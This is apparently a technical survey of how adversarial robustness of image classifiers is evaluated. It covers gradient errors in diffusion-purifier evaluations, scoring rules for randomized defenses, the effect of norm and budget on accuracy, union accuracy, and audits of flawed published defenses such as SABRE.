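*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compares several of these defenses on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity distance of 8/255. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that guides denoising with the original image, and ADP is the last of the nine defenses in the table.

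| Purifier | BPDA | Adjoint | Direct or surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | Not tested | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | Not tested | 33.48% |

Replacing BPDA with a better gradient, computed through a surrogate process, lowered GDMP's accuracy under attack by more than 51 points, to 24.06%. Kassis and colleagues later used full gradients and measured 19.53%, scoring each image on one draw. For DiffPure, *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% with full gradients, within about a point of Lee and Kim's figure. Lee and Kim's result for ADP is also close to the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues found.

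*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes BPDA's poor performance here to its assumption that cleaning an image barely changes it. That assumption held for blurring and JPEG compression, which left clean images nearly the same, but not for diffusion purifiers, which made larger, structured changes.

Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack was weaker than PGD with averaging, under both norms:

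| Purifier | L-infinity 8/255, AutoAttack | L-infinity 8/255, PGD with EOT | L2 0.5, AutoAttack | L2 0.5, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 63.60% | 46.84% | 81.70% | 79.45% |
| ADP | 59.53% | 33.48% | 79.57% | 73.32% |

They recommend PGD with direct gradients averaged over random draws, or with a surrogate process if memory runs out. Their later experiments use 200 steps with 20 draws each, which requires 4,000 gradients per image.

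### When the code drops part of the gradient

An evaluator who tries to use full gradients can still compute them incorrectly. Kassis and colleagues found errors in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined. Some programs recomputed a denoising round at a slightly different noise level from the original because of rounding. Others didn't reuse the same random numbers, or ignored the ways a guided purifier uses the original image.

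The most damaging error occurs when a purifier itself follows a gradient and the software treats that gradient as a constant. Suppose a purifier updates one pixel value z by taking a single gradient descent step of size 0.5 on 1.5(z − 0.4)². The gradient is 3(z − 0.4), so an input of 0.60 becomes 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30, and an input of 0.62 becomes 0.62 − 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.29. Raising the input lowers the output, and the true derivative is −0.5. Treating the gradient as a constant gives +1 instead, so the attack moves the pixel the wrong way. The correct calculation requires second derivatives, which common software leaves out unless the evaluator asks for them.

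This error especially affects MimicDiffusion, which generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Without second derivatives, the attacker therefore gets no meaningful gradient. MimicDiffusion's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues used the corrected gradient with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and measured 25.78% accuracy under a majority vote over 128 draws, and 2.73% when a single wrong draw counted as a failure.

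Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, found the same fault in the evaluation of CLIPure, which also optimises each image before classifying it. After they restored the missing part of the gradient, the accuracy of CLIPure's two versions under AutoAttack at the same budget fell from 91.1% and 88.0% to 0%. Averaging over more draws would not have helped, because every draw's gradient was missing the same part.

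### One draw, a majority vote or repeated tries

Even with a perfect attack, the accuracy of a random defense depends on how the evaluator counts errors. Suppose the defense mislabels an attacked image on a share p of its draws, independently each time. The chance that the image counts as correct is

- 1 − p if the evaluator scores one draw.
- (1 − p)ᴷ if the attacker may submit the image K times and needs only one success.
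- the chance that fewer than half of K draws are wrong, if the defense takes a majority vote over an odd number K and every wrong draw gives the same label.

| Share of draws misread | One draw | Majority of 11 draws | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | Almost 100% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 99.97% | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 75.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 60% | 40% | 24.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

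An image misread on 10% of draws counts as 90% correct when results are averaged over draws, almost always correct under the vote, and almost surely wrong if the attacker gets many tries. The vote changes the defense itself and takes eleven times as much computation. Repeated tries give the attacker more chances without changing the defense. An attacker who could submit the image 50 times to the defense with the vote would have only about a 1.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

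The right rule depends on where the classifier runs. Wang and colleagues have in mind a login system that blocks a user after about ten failures. Kassis and colleagues reply that a spammer can retry without limit. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) finds that randomness is often unnecessary for robustness, and recommends evaluating a deterministic version alongside any random defense.

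Scoring by repeated tries lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. Wang and colleagues measured this for DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The attack in the last two rows is DiffHammer:

| | Average over draws | Correct on all ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| L2, 0.5 | 74.49% | 41.41% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 42.54% | 22.66% |

The 22.66% should be compared with 76.56%, because the usual clean accuracy of about 91% is calculated by a different rule. Putting a purifier in front of a robust network could also make it less robust. Adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained network with 60.0% robust accuracy lowered that accuracy to about 52% on average, and to about 35% when all ten draws had to be correct.

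Kassis and colleagues repeated these tests with corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images, allowing L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. They also evaluated a majority vote over ten random draws.

| Attack | DiffPure, all ten correct | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, all ten correct | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
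| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Changing only the scoring rule shifts DiffPure's result under BPDA by 39 points. AutoAttack does much better here than in Lee and Kim's tests, which suggests its weakness there came partly from its gradients.

Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffHammer's selection of draws is unnecessary once the gradients are right, but the evidence is mixed. Selection helped the attack by 7 points on DiffPure when all ten draws had to be correct, a gain they attribute to chance. It hurt the attack by almost 9 points on GDMP when a vote over the draws decided the label. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks.

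The "all ten correct" test is also stricter than it sounds, because the attack checks ten draws at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first error. An image may therefore be tested on as many as 1,000 draws. If the classifier mislabels an image on only 0.1% of draws, the image would fail about 63% of the time over 1,000 draws. The evaluator can avoid this by saving the attacked image and scoring it again on fresh draws.

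A defense that combines many draws needs enough of them to give a stable label. With too few, one unlucky set of draws can make an attack appear to succeed. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which averages the network's outputs over draws instead of counting votes, needed about 150 draws for a stable result, while evaluations at the time typically used 10 to 30. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that averaging class probabilities worked better than a majority vote for the random image transformations it studied.

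### An attack with a perceptual limit

With majority voting, DiffPure had 39.45% accuracy at 8/255. Kassis and colleagues then replaced the distance budget with a perceptual one, an LPIPS score of at most 0.05. Their attack passes the image through a chain of adjustable filters that blend each pixel with its neighbours. The resulting changes are smooth and cover wide areas, so random noise hides them less than it hides pixel-by-pixel changes.

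This attack left DiffPure with 2.73% or 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the classifier, and GDMP with at most 0.39%, when each prediction was a majority vote over 128 draws. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight draws, accuracy was between 0% and 0.39%.

These results are not directly comparable to the 39.45%. An LPIPS limit does not cap the L2 or L-infinity norm, so some attacked images may lie far outside the 8/255 budget. The results show that DiffPure fails against smooth changes that people would probably not notice, but they don't refute a claim about L-infinity robustness.

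### TARO

Wesego and Rooshenas designed TARO, a purifier that has kept high accuracy in tests where others fell to 0%. It cleans each image by optimisation. At every step, it adds a little noise to one copy of the image and more to another, then denoises both. The noisier copy gives a coarse estimate c, which keeps less of the attack but also less detail. The other gives a fine estimate f. TARO moves the image toward c + γ(f − c). With γ = 1.5, estimates of 0.50 and 0.54 for a pixel value give a target of 0.56, which exaggerates the detail that the coarse estimate lost.

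TARO-2 uses two noise levels in this way. TARO-2-AA adds a network trained to recognise adversarial perturbations. AAOpt, an earlier purifier by the same researchers, also uses such a network. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with a separate column for each kind of limit.

| Purifier | L-infinity 8/255, PGD with EOT | L2 0.5, PGD with EOT | AutoAttack with EOT, norm not stated | Perceptual limit, filter attack |
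|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 51.25% | 82.11% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 86.40% | 85.54% | 85.41% |
| TARO-2 | 88.27% | 69.21% | 71.09% | Not tested |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91% | 88.19% | 87.50% | 90.10% |

The PGD columns are the weakest evidence, because the attack ran for only 20 steps and approximated the gradient with a single step of the purifier. The AutoAttack test took the gradient through the whole optimisation, but it used only 128 images, and its description omits the norm and budget. If the budget was 8/255 in L-infinity, the better gradient lowered TARO-2's accuracy by about 17 points. If it was 0.5 in L2, the AutoAttack accuracy of 71.09% is close to the PGD result.

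TARO-2-AA remained robust in every column. The perceptual test used 64 images, so its margin of error is about 7 points, far too small to explain the difference from DiffPure's 0%. But the extra network was trained on generated attacks, and Wesego and Rooshenas acknowledge that this kind of defense depends on which attacks are used in training. The purifier's designers also ran all these tests themselves. DiffPure and MimicDiffusion did well in their own designers' tests too, until other researchers corrected the gradients. A more demanding test of TARO-2-AA would follow the full optimisation for several hundred steps, at a stated norm and budget, and score the saved images on new random draws.

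## How norm and budget change the reported accuracy

With the same model and attack, changing the budget can take a classifier's accuracy from respectable to zero. Lindqvist attacked an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 with 100-step PGD at several L2 budgets. The table shows the results beside those for two ResNet-50s from MadryLab under 100-step PGD, one undefended and one adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3.0.

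| L2 budget | Undefended (Lindqvist) | Undefended (MadryLab) | Adversarially trained (MadryLab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.26% | 76.13% | 57.90% |
| 0.5 | 34.27% | 2.98% | 54.42% |
| 1.0 | 4.32% | 0.37% | 50.67% |
| 2.0 | 0.19% | 0.14% | 43.02% |
| 3.0 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 35.09% |

Lindqvist's undefended network still labels a third of the images correctly at an L2 budget of 0.5 and almost none at 2.0. Under L-infinity, its accuracy is already 0.00% at 4/255, the smallest budget tested, so an evaluator would have to test smaller budgets to see where it fails.

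The two undefended networks' accuracies under attack differ by 31 points at a budget of 0.5, although their clean accuracies are about one point apart. The attack is the more likely cause. Lindqvist's PGD tries to produce one randomly chosen wrong label out of 999, which is often impossible at a small budget even when the image could be changed enough to get some other wrong label. MadryLab does not state whether its PGD is targeted, but an untargeted attack would explain the gap. At a budget of 3.0, an attack can produce almost any label, and the difference disappears.

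Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 18 points compared with MadryLab's undefended network, but raises it by 51 points at a budget of 0.5. The adversarially trained network's accuracy falls slowly as the budget grows, by about 23 points between 0 and 3.0.

The apparent benefit of a defense also depends on the budget. Lindqvist's mirroring defense, tested against an attacker unaware of it, scores 76.13% at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 73.74% at 3.0. Its lead over the undefended network grows from 42 points to 74, but only because the undefended network's accuracy falls. Accuracy that drops this little as the budget grows is also a sign of a weak attack. At an L-infinity budget of 16/255, the mirroring defense still scores 70.13%, while MadryLab's ImageNet networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255 score 1.37% and 4.82%.

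### How to build the curve

Each test image has a distance rᵢ, the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel it. If the classifier mislabels the unaltered image, rᵢ is 0. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose distance is greater than ε:

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [rᵢ > ε]

The curve of accuracy against budget starts at clean accuracy and cannot rise as the budget grows. It reaches 50% at the median distance needed to cause a misclassification, and the area under it equals the mean of those distances.

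Dong, Fu and colleagues describe two ways to find these distances in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*. An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, such as Carlini and Wagner's, gives the whole curve in one run, because the evaluator can count how many perturbations fit within each budget. PGD needs a fixed budget, so the evaluator runs a binary search over budgets for each image. If PGD succeeds at 16/255, the evaluator tries 8/255, then 4/255 if that succeeds or 12/255 if it fails. After four rounds, the evaluator knows the distance to within 1/255.

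The step size has to change with the budget. Both MadryLab and Lindqvist set it to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, so the steps can cover 2.5ε in total, enough to cross a region 2ε wide. A step size suited to 8/255 would be too coarse at 1/255 and might be too small at 32/255.

Measured accuracy can rise as the budget grows, even though true accuracy can't. Shirian and colleagues found an example with their capped L1 attacks. On one ImageNet network, a cap of 4/255 per entry raised an attack's success rate from 63.50% to 67.25%, although every perturbation within the cap was also available without it. The attack had searched the smaller region better. An evaluator should therefore count any adversarial image found at a small budget as a success at every larger one. Starting from the smallest budget also saves work, because the evaluator can drop each image once an attack has succeeded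 on it.

### When the budget picks the winner

Two curves can cross when one classifier resists small changes on nearly every image and another resists large changes on fewer images. Suppose classifier A has distances of 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9 on five images, in units of 1/255, and classifier B has 0, 3, 10, 12 and 15. At a budget of 4/255, A is right on all five images and B is right on three. At 8/255, A is right on one and B is still right on three.

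MadryLab's CIFAR-10 networks show the same effect. All four are ResNet-50s that differ in the L2 budget used for adversarial training. The accuracies are for 100-step PGD, with the best in each row in bold.

| Test budget (L2) | Undefended | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **95.25%** | 92.77% | 90.83% | 81.62% |
| 0.25 | 7.34% | 81.19% | **82.31%** | 75.53% |
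| 0.5 | 0.14% | 62.13% | **70.11%** | 68.61% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 20.66% | 40.22% | **52.61%** |
| 2.0 | 0.00% | 0.46% | 4.97% | **18.05%** |

At the usual budget of 0.5, the network trained at 0.5 is 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the one trained at 1.0, but at a budget of 1.0 it is 12.4 points less accurate. With straight lines between the measured points, the area under the accuracy curve up to a budget of 2.0 is about 0.91 for the first network and 1.03 for the second. The second network is therefore more robust by average distance, although it is less accurate at the budget most papers report. It also mislabels twice as many unaltered images, which is not obvious from the average distance.

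A tie at one budget can be misleading because the networks may differ at another. MadryLab's ImageNet networks trained at L-infinity 4/255 and 8/255 score 33.38% and 33.03% when tested at 4/255. On unmodified images, they score 62.42% and 47.91%, so most users would prefer the first. But at 8/255, the first scores 12.73% and the second 19.52%.

Crossings can also have causes other than training budgets. Dong and colleagues attacked eight CIFAR-10 networks with 11 L-infinity attacks. The next table gives results for four of these networks under the basic iterative method, which is very similar to PGD. Convex is a training method with provable guarantees, and RSE averages predictions over random noise injected into the network.

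| Defense | Clean | Median distance | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.030 | 48.3% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 0.037 | 56.8% |
| Convex | 66.3% | 0.016 | 34.3% |
| RSE | 86.1% | 0.018 | 23.5% |

TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that sometimes masks gradients, starts 2.4 points behind ordinary adversarial training but leads by 8.5 points at 8/255. Dong and colleagues report that it still leads at 0.05 but is behind again at 0.15, so the accuracy curves cross at least twice. The later crossing matters less in practice because 0.15 (about 38/255) is not far below 0.2, the budget at which most CIFAR-10 pictures become unrecognisable.

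Whether Convex or RSE is more accurate depends on the budget, even within the usual range. RSE has the larger median distance, so at a budget of 0.017 it classifies more than half the images correctly, while Convex classifies fewer than half correctly. At 8/255, or 0.031, Convex leads by almost 11 percentage points. Their ranking in a paper would therefore depend on whether it reported median distance or accuracy at 8/255.

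### Leaderboard scores by norm

Bunzel also compiled AutoAttack results for RobustBench's L2 ranking on CIFAR-10, shown here below the L-infinity ones:

| Track | Models | Mean clean | Mean robust | Best robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 75.28% |
| L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 87.28% |

The means differ by 23 points, but the two tracks contain different models. A fairer comparison uses training recipes that appear in both. The tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with RobustBench contain 14 pairs from the same paper with the same network design, one trained for each norm. Five of them are:

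| Recipe | L-infinity: clean | L-infinity: robust | L2: clean | L2: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra images from a diffusion model, large network | 93.25% | 70.69% | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| The same, smaller network | 92.44% | 67.31% | 95.16% | 83.68% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 85.36% | 56.17% | 88.51% | 73.66% |
| MadryLab's ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 49.25% | 90.83% | 69.24% |
| Margin maximisation | 84.36% | 41.44% | 88.02% | 66.09% |

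The L2 score is 14 to 25 points higher across the 14 pairs, with an average of about 18. The track averages differ by 23 points, so about five of those points come from differences in which models each track contains.

When networks are trained for the norm used to attack them, changing the norm affects their scores much more than their ranking. The seven best recipes come in the same order under both norms, as do the two worst. Only three pairs swap places, and the recipes in each pair are within 0.7 points of each other under L-infinity.

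Whether an L2 attack is weaker than an L-infinity attack depends on the budgets. Bunzel describes L2 at 0.5 as a weaker threat than L-infinity at 8/255, but this comparison doesn't extend to larger L2 budgets. MadryLab tested CIFAR-10 networks under 100-step PGD, each at the norm and budget used to train it. The L-infinity 8/255 network scores 53.29% and the L2 0.5 network scores 70.11%. The L2 1.0 network scores 52.61%, about the same as the L-infinity network.

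The choice of attack also changes the gap between the norms. Replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers MadryLab's L-infinity accuracy by 4.0 points, to 49.25%, but lowers its L2 accuracy at a budget of 0.5 by only 0.9 points, to 69.24%. This widens the gap from 17 points to 20.

Bunzel's two best entries use MeanSparse, which flattens small variations in a network's features. The RobustBench tables from Croce and colleagues give lower accuracies for the same entries, 73.10% for L-infinity and 84.33% for L2, probably because Bunzel used the AutoAttack results while the tables list the lowest accuracy any attack has reached. By these lower figures, all six MeanSparse networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are slightly less robust than the corresponding networks without it. The network that set the 72.08% record in 2024 is listed at 68.94%, below the 71.07% it was meant to improve on. If this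 explanation is right, the gain that MeanSparse showed under AutoAttack disappears under stronger attacks.

On RobustBench, the most robust models are a network from Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% accuracy under L-infinity attacks, and the large network trained on diffusion-generated images, with 84.97% under L2 attacks. Bunzel notes that even the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

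### Training for one norm and testing with the other

An attacker does not have to use the norm the defender trained for. A linear classifier shows why robustness under one norm may not carry over. Suppose the correct label leads by m, and the lead changes with the image according to a vector of weights w. Within a budget of ε, an attacker can reduce the lead by at most ε‖w‖₁ under L-infinity, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and by at most ε‖w‖₂ under L2. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the smallest perturbations that remove the lead have norms

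L-infinity: m / ‖w‖₁

L2: m / ‖w‖₂

On an image with four entries, suppose classifier A has weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and a lead of 0.10, so its distance is 0.10 in both norms. Classifier B has weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and a lead of 0.15. Its weights have a Euclidean length of 1 but an absolute sum of 2, so its distance is 0.15 in L2 and 0.075 in L-infinity. B is therefore more robust than A in L2 but less robust in L-infinity. Spreading the weights over more entries widens the gap between a classifier's two distances, which on a CIFAR-10 image can differ by a factor of up to 55.

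In practice, some robustness carries over from one norm to the other. Dong and colleagues find that networks adversarially trained for L-infinity also resist L2 attacks and are the most robust of the defenses tested. How much carries over is hard to predict from results in one norm. On CIFAR-10, every change allowed by an L-infinity budget of 8/255 is also allowed by an L2 budget of 1.74. MadryLab's network trained at L2 1.0 has 18.05% accuracy under PGD at L2 2.0, so if PGD missed few adversarial images there, the network's accuracy at L-infinity 8/255 is at least about 18%. The only certain upper limit from these results is close to its clean accuracy of 81.62%, so getting a useful figure requires running the L-infinity attack.

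The norm used in training also affects accuracy on images damaged by something other than an attack. Croce and colleagues list results for CIFAR-10 images with fog, blur, noise and similar effects. With one training recipe, the L2-trained network is 88.23% accurate on these images and the L-infinity-trained network 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary network. Part of the L2 network's advantage comes from its higher clean accuracy, 95.74% against 92.23%. Here too, average accuracy can be high while accuracy on one type of damage is low. On 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, an ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three networks trained for L-infinity scored between 22.0% and 38.8%.

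### Surviving both norms

If the attacker may choose either norm, an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under both attacks. The share of such images is called union accuracy, because the attacker can search the union of the two regions. It cannot be calculated from the two separate accuracies alone.

Suppose an evaluator tests two networks on ten images, numbered 1 to 10:

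| | Survive L-infinity | Survive L2 | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1–5 (50%) | 1–5 (50%) | 1–5 (50%) |
| Network B | 1–6 (60%) | 5–10 (60%) | 5–6 (20%) |

Network B has the higher accuracy under each norm separately, but by far the lower accuracy when the attacker can choose the norm for each image (union accuracy). Averaging B's two single-norm accuracies would give 60%, three times its union accuracy of 20%.

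The separate scores do set limits. Write c for clean accuracy, a for accuracy under L-infinity and b for accuracy under L2. The L-infinity attack changes the label on a share c − a of the images and the L2 attack on a share c − b. If the attacks succeed on entirely different images, the two losses add up. If one attack succeeds on every image the other does, only the larger loss counts. So

a + b − c ≤ union accuracy ≤ the smaller of a and b

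and the lower limit is 0 if a + b − c is negative. Lindqvist's mirroring defense has 77.15% clean accuracy, 74.27% at L-infinity 4/255 and 73.74% at L2 3.0 against the unaware attacker. Its union accuracy against that attacker is therefore between about 70.9% and 73.7%. The range is narrow because neither attack did much. For a network with 93% clean accuracy and 70% under each norm, it runs from 47% to 70%, too wide to be of much use.

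These limits apply only when the same network is tested against both attacks. RobustBench lists the large network trained on diffusion-generated images at 70.69% for L-infinity and 84.97% for L2, but the clean accuracies differ, so these are two separately trained networks and a company can't get both figures by installing one classifier. RobustBench doesn't rank networks by the share of images they classify correctly under both attacks, so its tables don't show which single network is best against an attacker who may use either norm.

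Measuring union accuracy takes little more work than testing both norms. The evaluator runs both attacks on the same images and the same weights, and records whether each attack succeeded on each image. If only the union matters, the L2 attack can skip every image that the classifier already gets wrong under the L-infinity attack.

A defender can also train a network to resist attacks under either norm, for example by attacking each training image under both and training on the version with the higher loss. The resulting network is usually less robust under each norm than a network trained for that norm alone. It will get a mediocre score on a leaderboard that tests one norm at a time, even if it is the better choice against an attacker who can use either norm.

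The union, where a change has to satisfy only one of the limits, is easy to confuse with the intersection, where it must satisfy both. The capped attacks of Shirian and colleagues, for example, must stay within both an L1 budget and a limit on every entry. Adding a required limit gives the attacker fewer options, so true robust accuracy can only stay the same or rise, whereas a union gives the attacker more options, so accuracy can only stay the same or fall. A caption that says "L2 and L-infinity" should state whether the evaluator tested the union or the intersection.

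### One budget or a curve

Dong and colleagues urge researchers to report curves as the main result, because a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. The crossings above support this advice. But a fixed budget has an advantage over curves because researchers cannot choose it to suit their own defense. The developer of MadryLab's network trained at L2 1.0 could make it look better than the one trained at 0.5 by reporting accuracy only at a budget of 1.0. A fixed budget also lets readers compare 98 models from different research groups without rerunning anything.

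An evaluator can get both benefits by giving the result at the usual budget first, with the curve beside it. Testing CIFAR-10 models at L-infinity budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and L2 budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, would have revealed most of the crossings described here. Choosing these budgets before the first attack prevents anyone from leaving out an inconvenient one. Where two curves cross, the evaluator should state the range of budgets in which each model leads instead of naming one winner.

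One norm is usually enough to tell which training recipe is better, since the 14 recipes on RobustBench rank almost identically under L2 and L-infinity. But an evaluator who wants to know what a particular classifier can withstand needs to measure accuracy under each norm and under their union, using that classifier's own weights.

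## Auditing a published table

A reader can often spot a faulty evaluation from the published numbers alone. An attacker who gets an extra option, such as more knowledge of the model or a larger allowed change to each image, can ignore it, so the option should not raise the defense's accuracy. If the reported accuracy rises by more than chance allows, at least one of the attacks was too weak.

### Four checks

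1. Accuracy never rises with the budget, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. At a very large budget it has to collapse. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, where an attacker can submit the same solid grey image every time, accuracy is at most 10% with ten equally common classes and 0.1% with ImageNet's thousand. The grey image is never further away in L2 than 14 on MNIST, 27.7 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels.
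2. More steps or random starts never help the defense, because the attacker can keep the best image found so far.
3. A tailored attack is at least as strong as a standard one, because its designer can fall back on the standard one.
4. Accuracy under attack never exceeds clean accuracy on the same images, if the unaltered image counts as one of the attacker's attempts.

A table can fail the second or fourth check simply because the program keeps only the last image of each run, since a late step may undo an earlier success. The evaluator should save every image that fools the classifier. For example, Durgule (2026) ran 20-step PGD from three random starts in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* and kept the worst result for each image.

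Durgule's results also help readers judge how fast accuracy should fall. On Fashion-MNIST, a network trained at an L-infinity budget of 0.1 scored 72.98% at that budget but 8.35% at 0.2. Between the same two budgets, the accuracy of a network trained at 0.2 fell only from 75.26% to 68.24%. A slow decline is therefore plausible within the budget used in training, but suspicious in a network trained without attacked images.

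The checks work only on results that share a budget. Durgule compares two networks using losses from attacks at a budget of 0.1 and accuracies from attacks at 0.2. Because the losses differed by only 0.052 while the accuracies differed by 60 points, Durgule concludes that an attack's average loss is a poor guide to robustness. At 0.1, however, the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points.

### Sampling error

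Some apparent violations are just chance. If a classifier survives the attack on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 70% accuracy on 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.21/1,000), or 2.8 percentage points either way. It falls to 0.4 points with all 50,000 ImageNet test images and rises to 12.7 points with 50 images. Lindqvist (2023), in *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, tested slow attacks on only 50 samples and the others on up to 500.

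The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near zero. If an attack fools the classifier on all 1,000 images, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true accuracy could still be about 0.3%.

Two results on different sets of 1,000 images need to differ by about 4 points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If both attacks use the same images, a smaller difference is enough, because only the images on which the attacks have different outcomes affect it. If 50 of the 1,000 images survive the first attack but not the second, and 20 survive the second but not the first, the difference is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. This comparison requires the saved results for each image, so a reader who has only the two percentages cannot make it.

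The margin covers only the choice of images. It does not allow for a weak attack, which can be wrong by far more.

### SABRE, a table that failed the checks

SABRE, a defense that filters noise out of an input before classifying it, was published at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading computer security conference. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) first criticised the published numbers and then found the fault in the code.

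On a set of speech recordings, SABRE's reported accuracy was 83.57% without an attack, 91.21% under FGSM, 95.40% under 7-step PGD and 95.68% under 20-step PGD. These results fail the second and fourth checks. SABRE's reported accuracy on MNIST was also over 60% at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, where no classifier can exceed 10%. Carlini gave GPT-4 a 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and GPT-4 identified both kinds of error.

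SABRE's developers replied that their filter also removes noise from unaltered inputs, and filters more strongly when it detects more noise. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) argues that submitting the unaltered input would then be a stronger attack than any the developers had used. On the 0.5 budget, they replied that an attack might not find the changes that theory says exist. That may be true of PGD, but an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey without searching.

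The cause was one line of evaluation code that replaced the usable gradients of SABRE's filter with BPDA's approximation, which treats the filter as if it changed nothing. When Carlini removed the line, accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 fell below 5%, and increasing the attack from 7 to 100 steps brought it to 0%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also fell to 0%.

The developers then added a rounding step that the paper had not described. Its gradient pointed away from adversarial images almost everywhere, so this time the attack needed BPDA. With it, attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded every time, though on a network Carlini had trained with the developers' code. A one-line change also broke a third version of the defense.

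### Four versions of each image and a vote

Lindqvist's symmetry defense is a harder case, because its tables contain nothing as plainly impossible as SABRE's. An attacker who knows that a defender mirrors each image can mirror it too. Lindqvist (2022), in *Symmetry Subgroup Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, an early version of the paper with the mirroring defense, therefore proposed a second defense that uses four versions of each image:

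- the image as submitted
- its mirror image
- its photographic negative
- the mirror image of the negative

The defense uses a single network, trained on all four kinds of image, to label the input, its mirror image, its negative and its mirrored negative. It returns a class if two of the four labels agree. In an example on Lindqvist's 2023 poster, the network labels an attacked photograph of an Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed, "snorkel" and its negative "panda". It labels the mirror image and the mirrored negative "Appenzeller", so the defense returns "Appenzeller".

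The rule does not cover every case, and Lindqvist does not say how ties are broken.

| Versions misread | Do any wrong labels agree? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not applicable | Correct label |
| 2 | No | Correct label |
| 2 | Yes | Tie |
| 3 or 4 | No | No class |
| 3 or 4 | Yes | Wrong label |

Once three versions are misclassified, the correct label has at most one vote and cannot win. The attack then succeeds even if the wrong votes are for different labels, unless the evaluator counts "no class" as a success for the defense.

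Mirroring and inverting the four versions, in any order, produces the same four versions, a property called closure. Because of closure, an attacker gains nothing by mirroring or inverting the finished image. But closure doesn't limit the perturbation or the loss the attack uses, which are what a tailored attack changes, so it doesn't support Lindqvist's argument that closure confines an attacker who knows the defense.

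### The two tables test different defenses

Lindqvist reports results against both attackers, but the defense changes along with the attacker. The zero-knowledge tables test a single mirroring or a single inversion, and the perfect-knowledge table tests the vote. At L-infinity 4/255, the results are:

| Defense | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Single mirroring | 74.27% | About 0% (derived earlier, not measured) |
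| Four-version vote | Not reported | 70.68–70.84% |

Keeping the defense secret is worth about 74 points for the single mirroring. For the vote, the tables don't include the results needed to calculate it. The difference between 74.27% and 70.68%, which is less than four points, doesn't measure the benefit of secrecy for either defense.

### Applying the checks

These are some of Lindqvist's ImageNet results. The result for the vote is a range because the attacker started from each of the four versions in turn. The Auto-PGD and Square results come from 1,000 randomly chosen images.

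| Attack | Undefended | Single mirroring, zero-knowledge | Vote, perfect-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.26% | 77.15% | 78.30% |
| L2 3.0, PGD | 0.03% | 73.74% | 69.75–69.89% |
| L2 3.0, Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 75.00% | 70.40–71.00% |
| L2 3.0, Auto-PGD, DLR | 37.90% | 79.20% | 77.70–78.00% |
| L-infinity 4/255, PGD | 0.00% | 74.27% | 70.68–70.84% |
| L-infinity 4/255, Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 71.80% | 66.50–68.10% |
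| L-infinity 0.05, Square | 4.90% | 47.50% | 47.70–49.00% |
| L-infinity 16/255, PGD | 0.00% | 70.13% | 65.16–65.32% |

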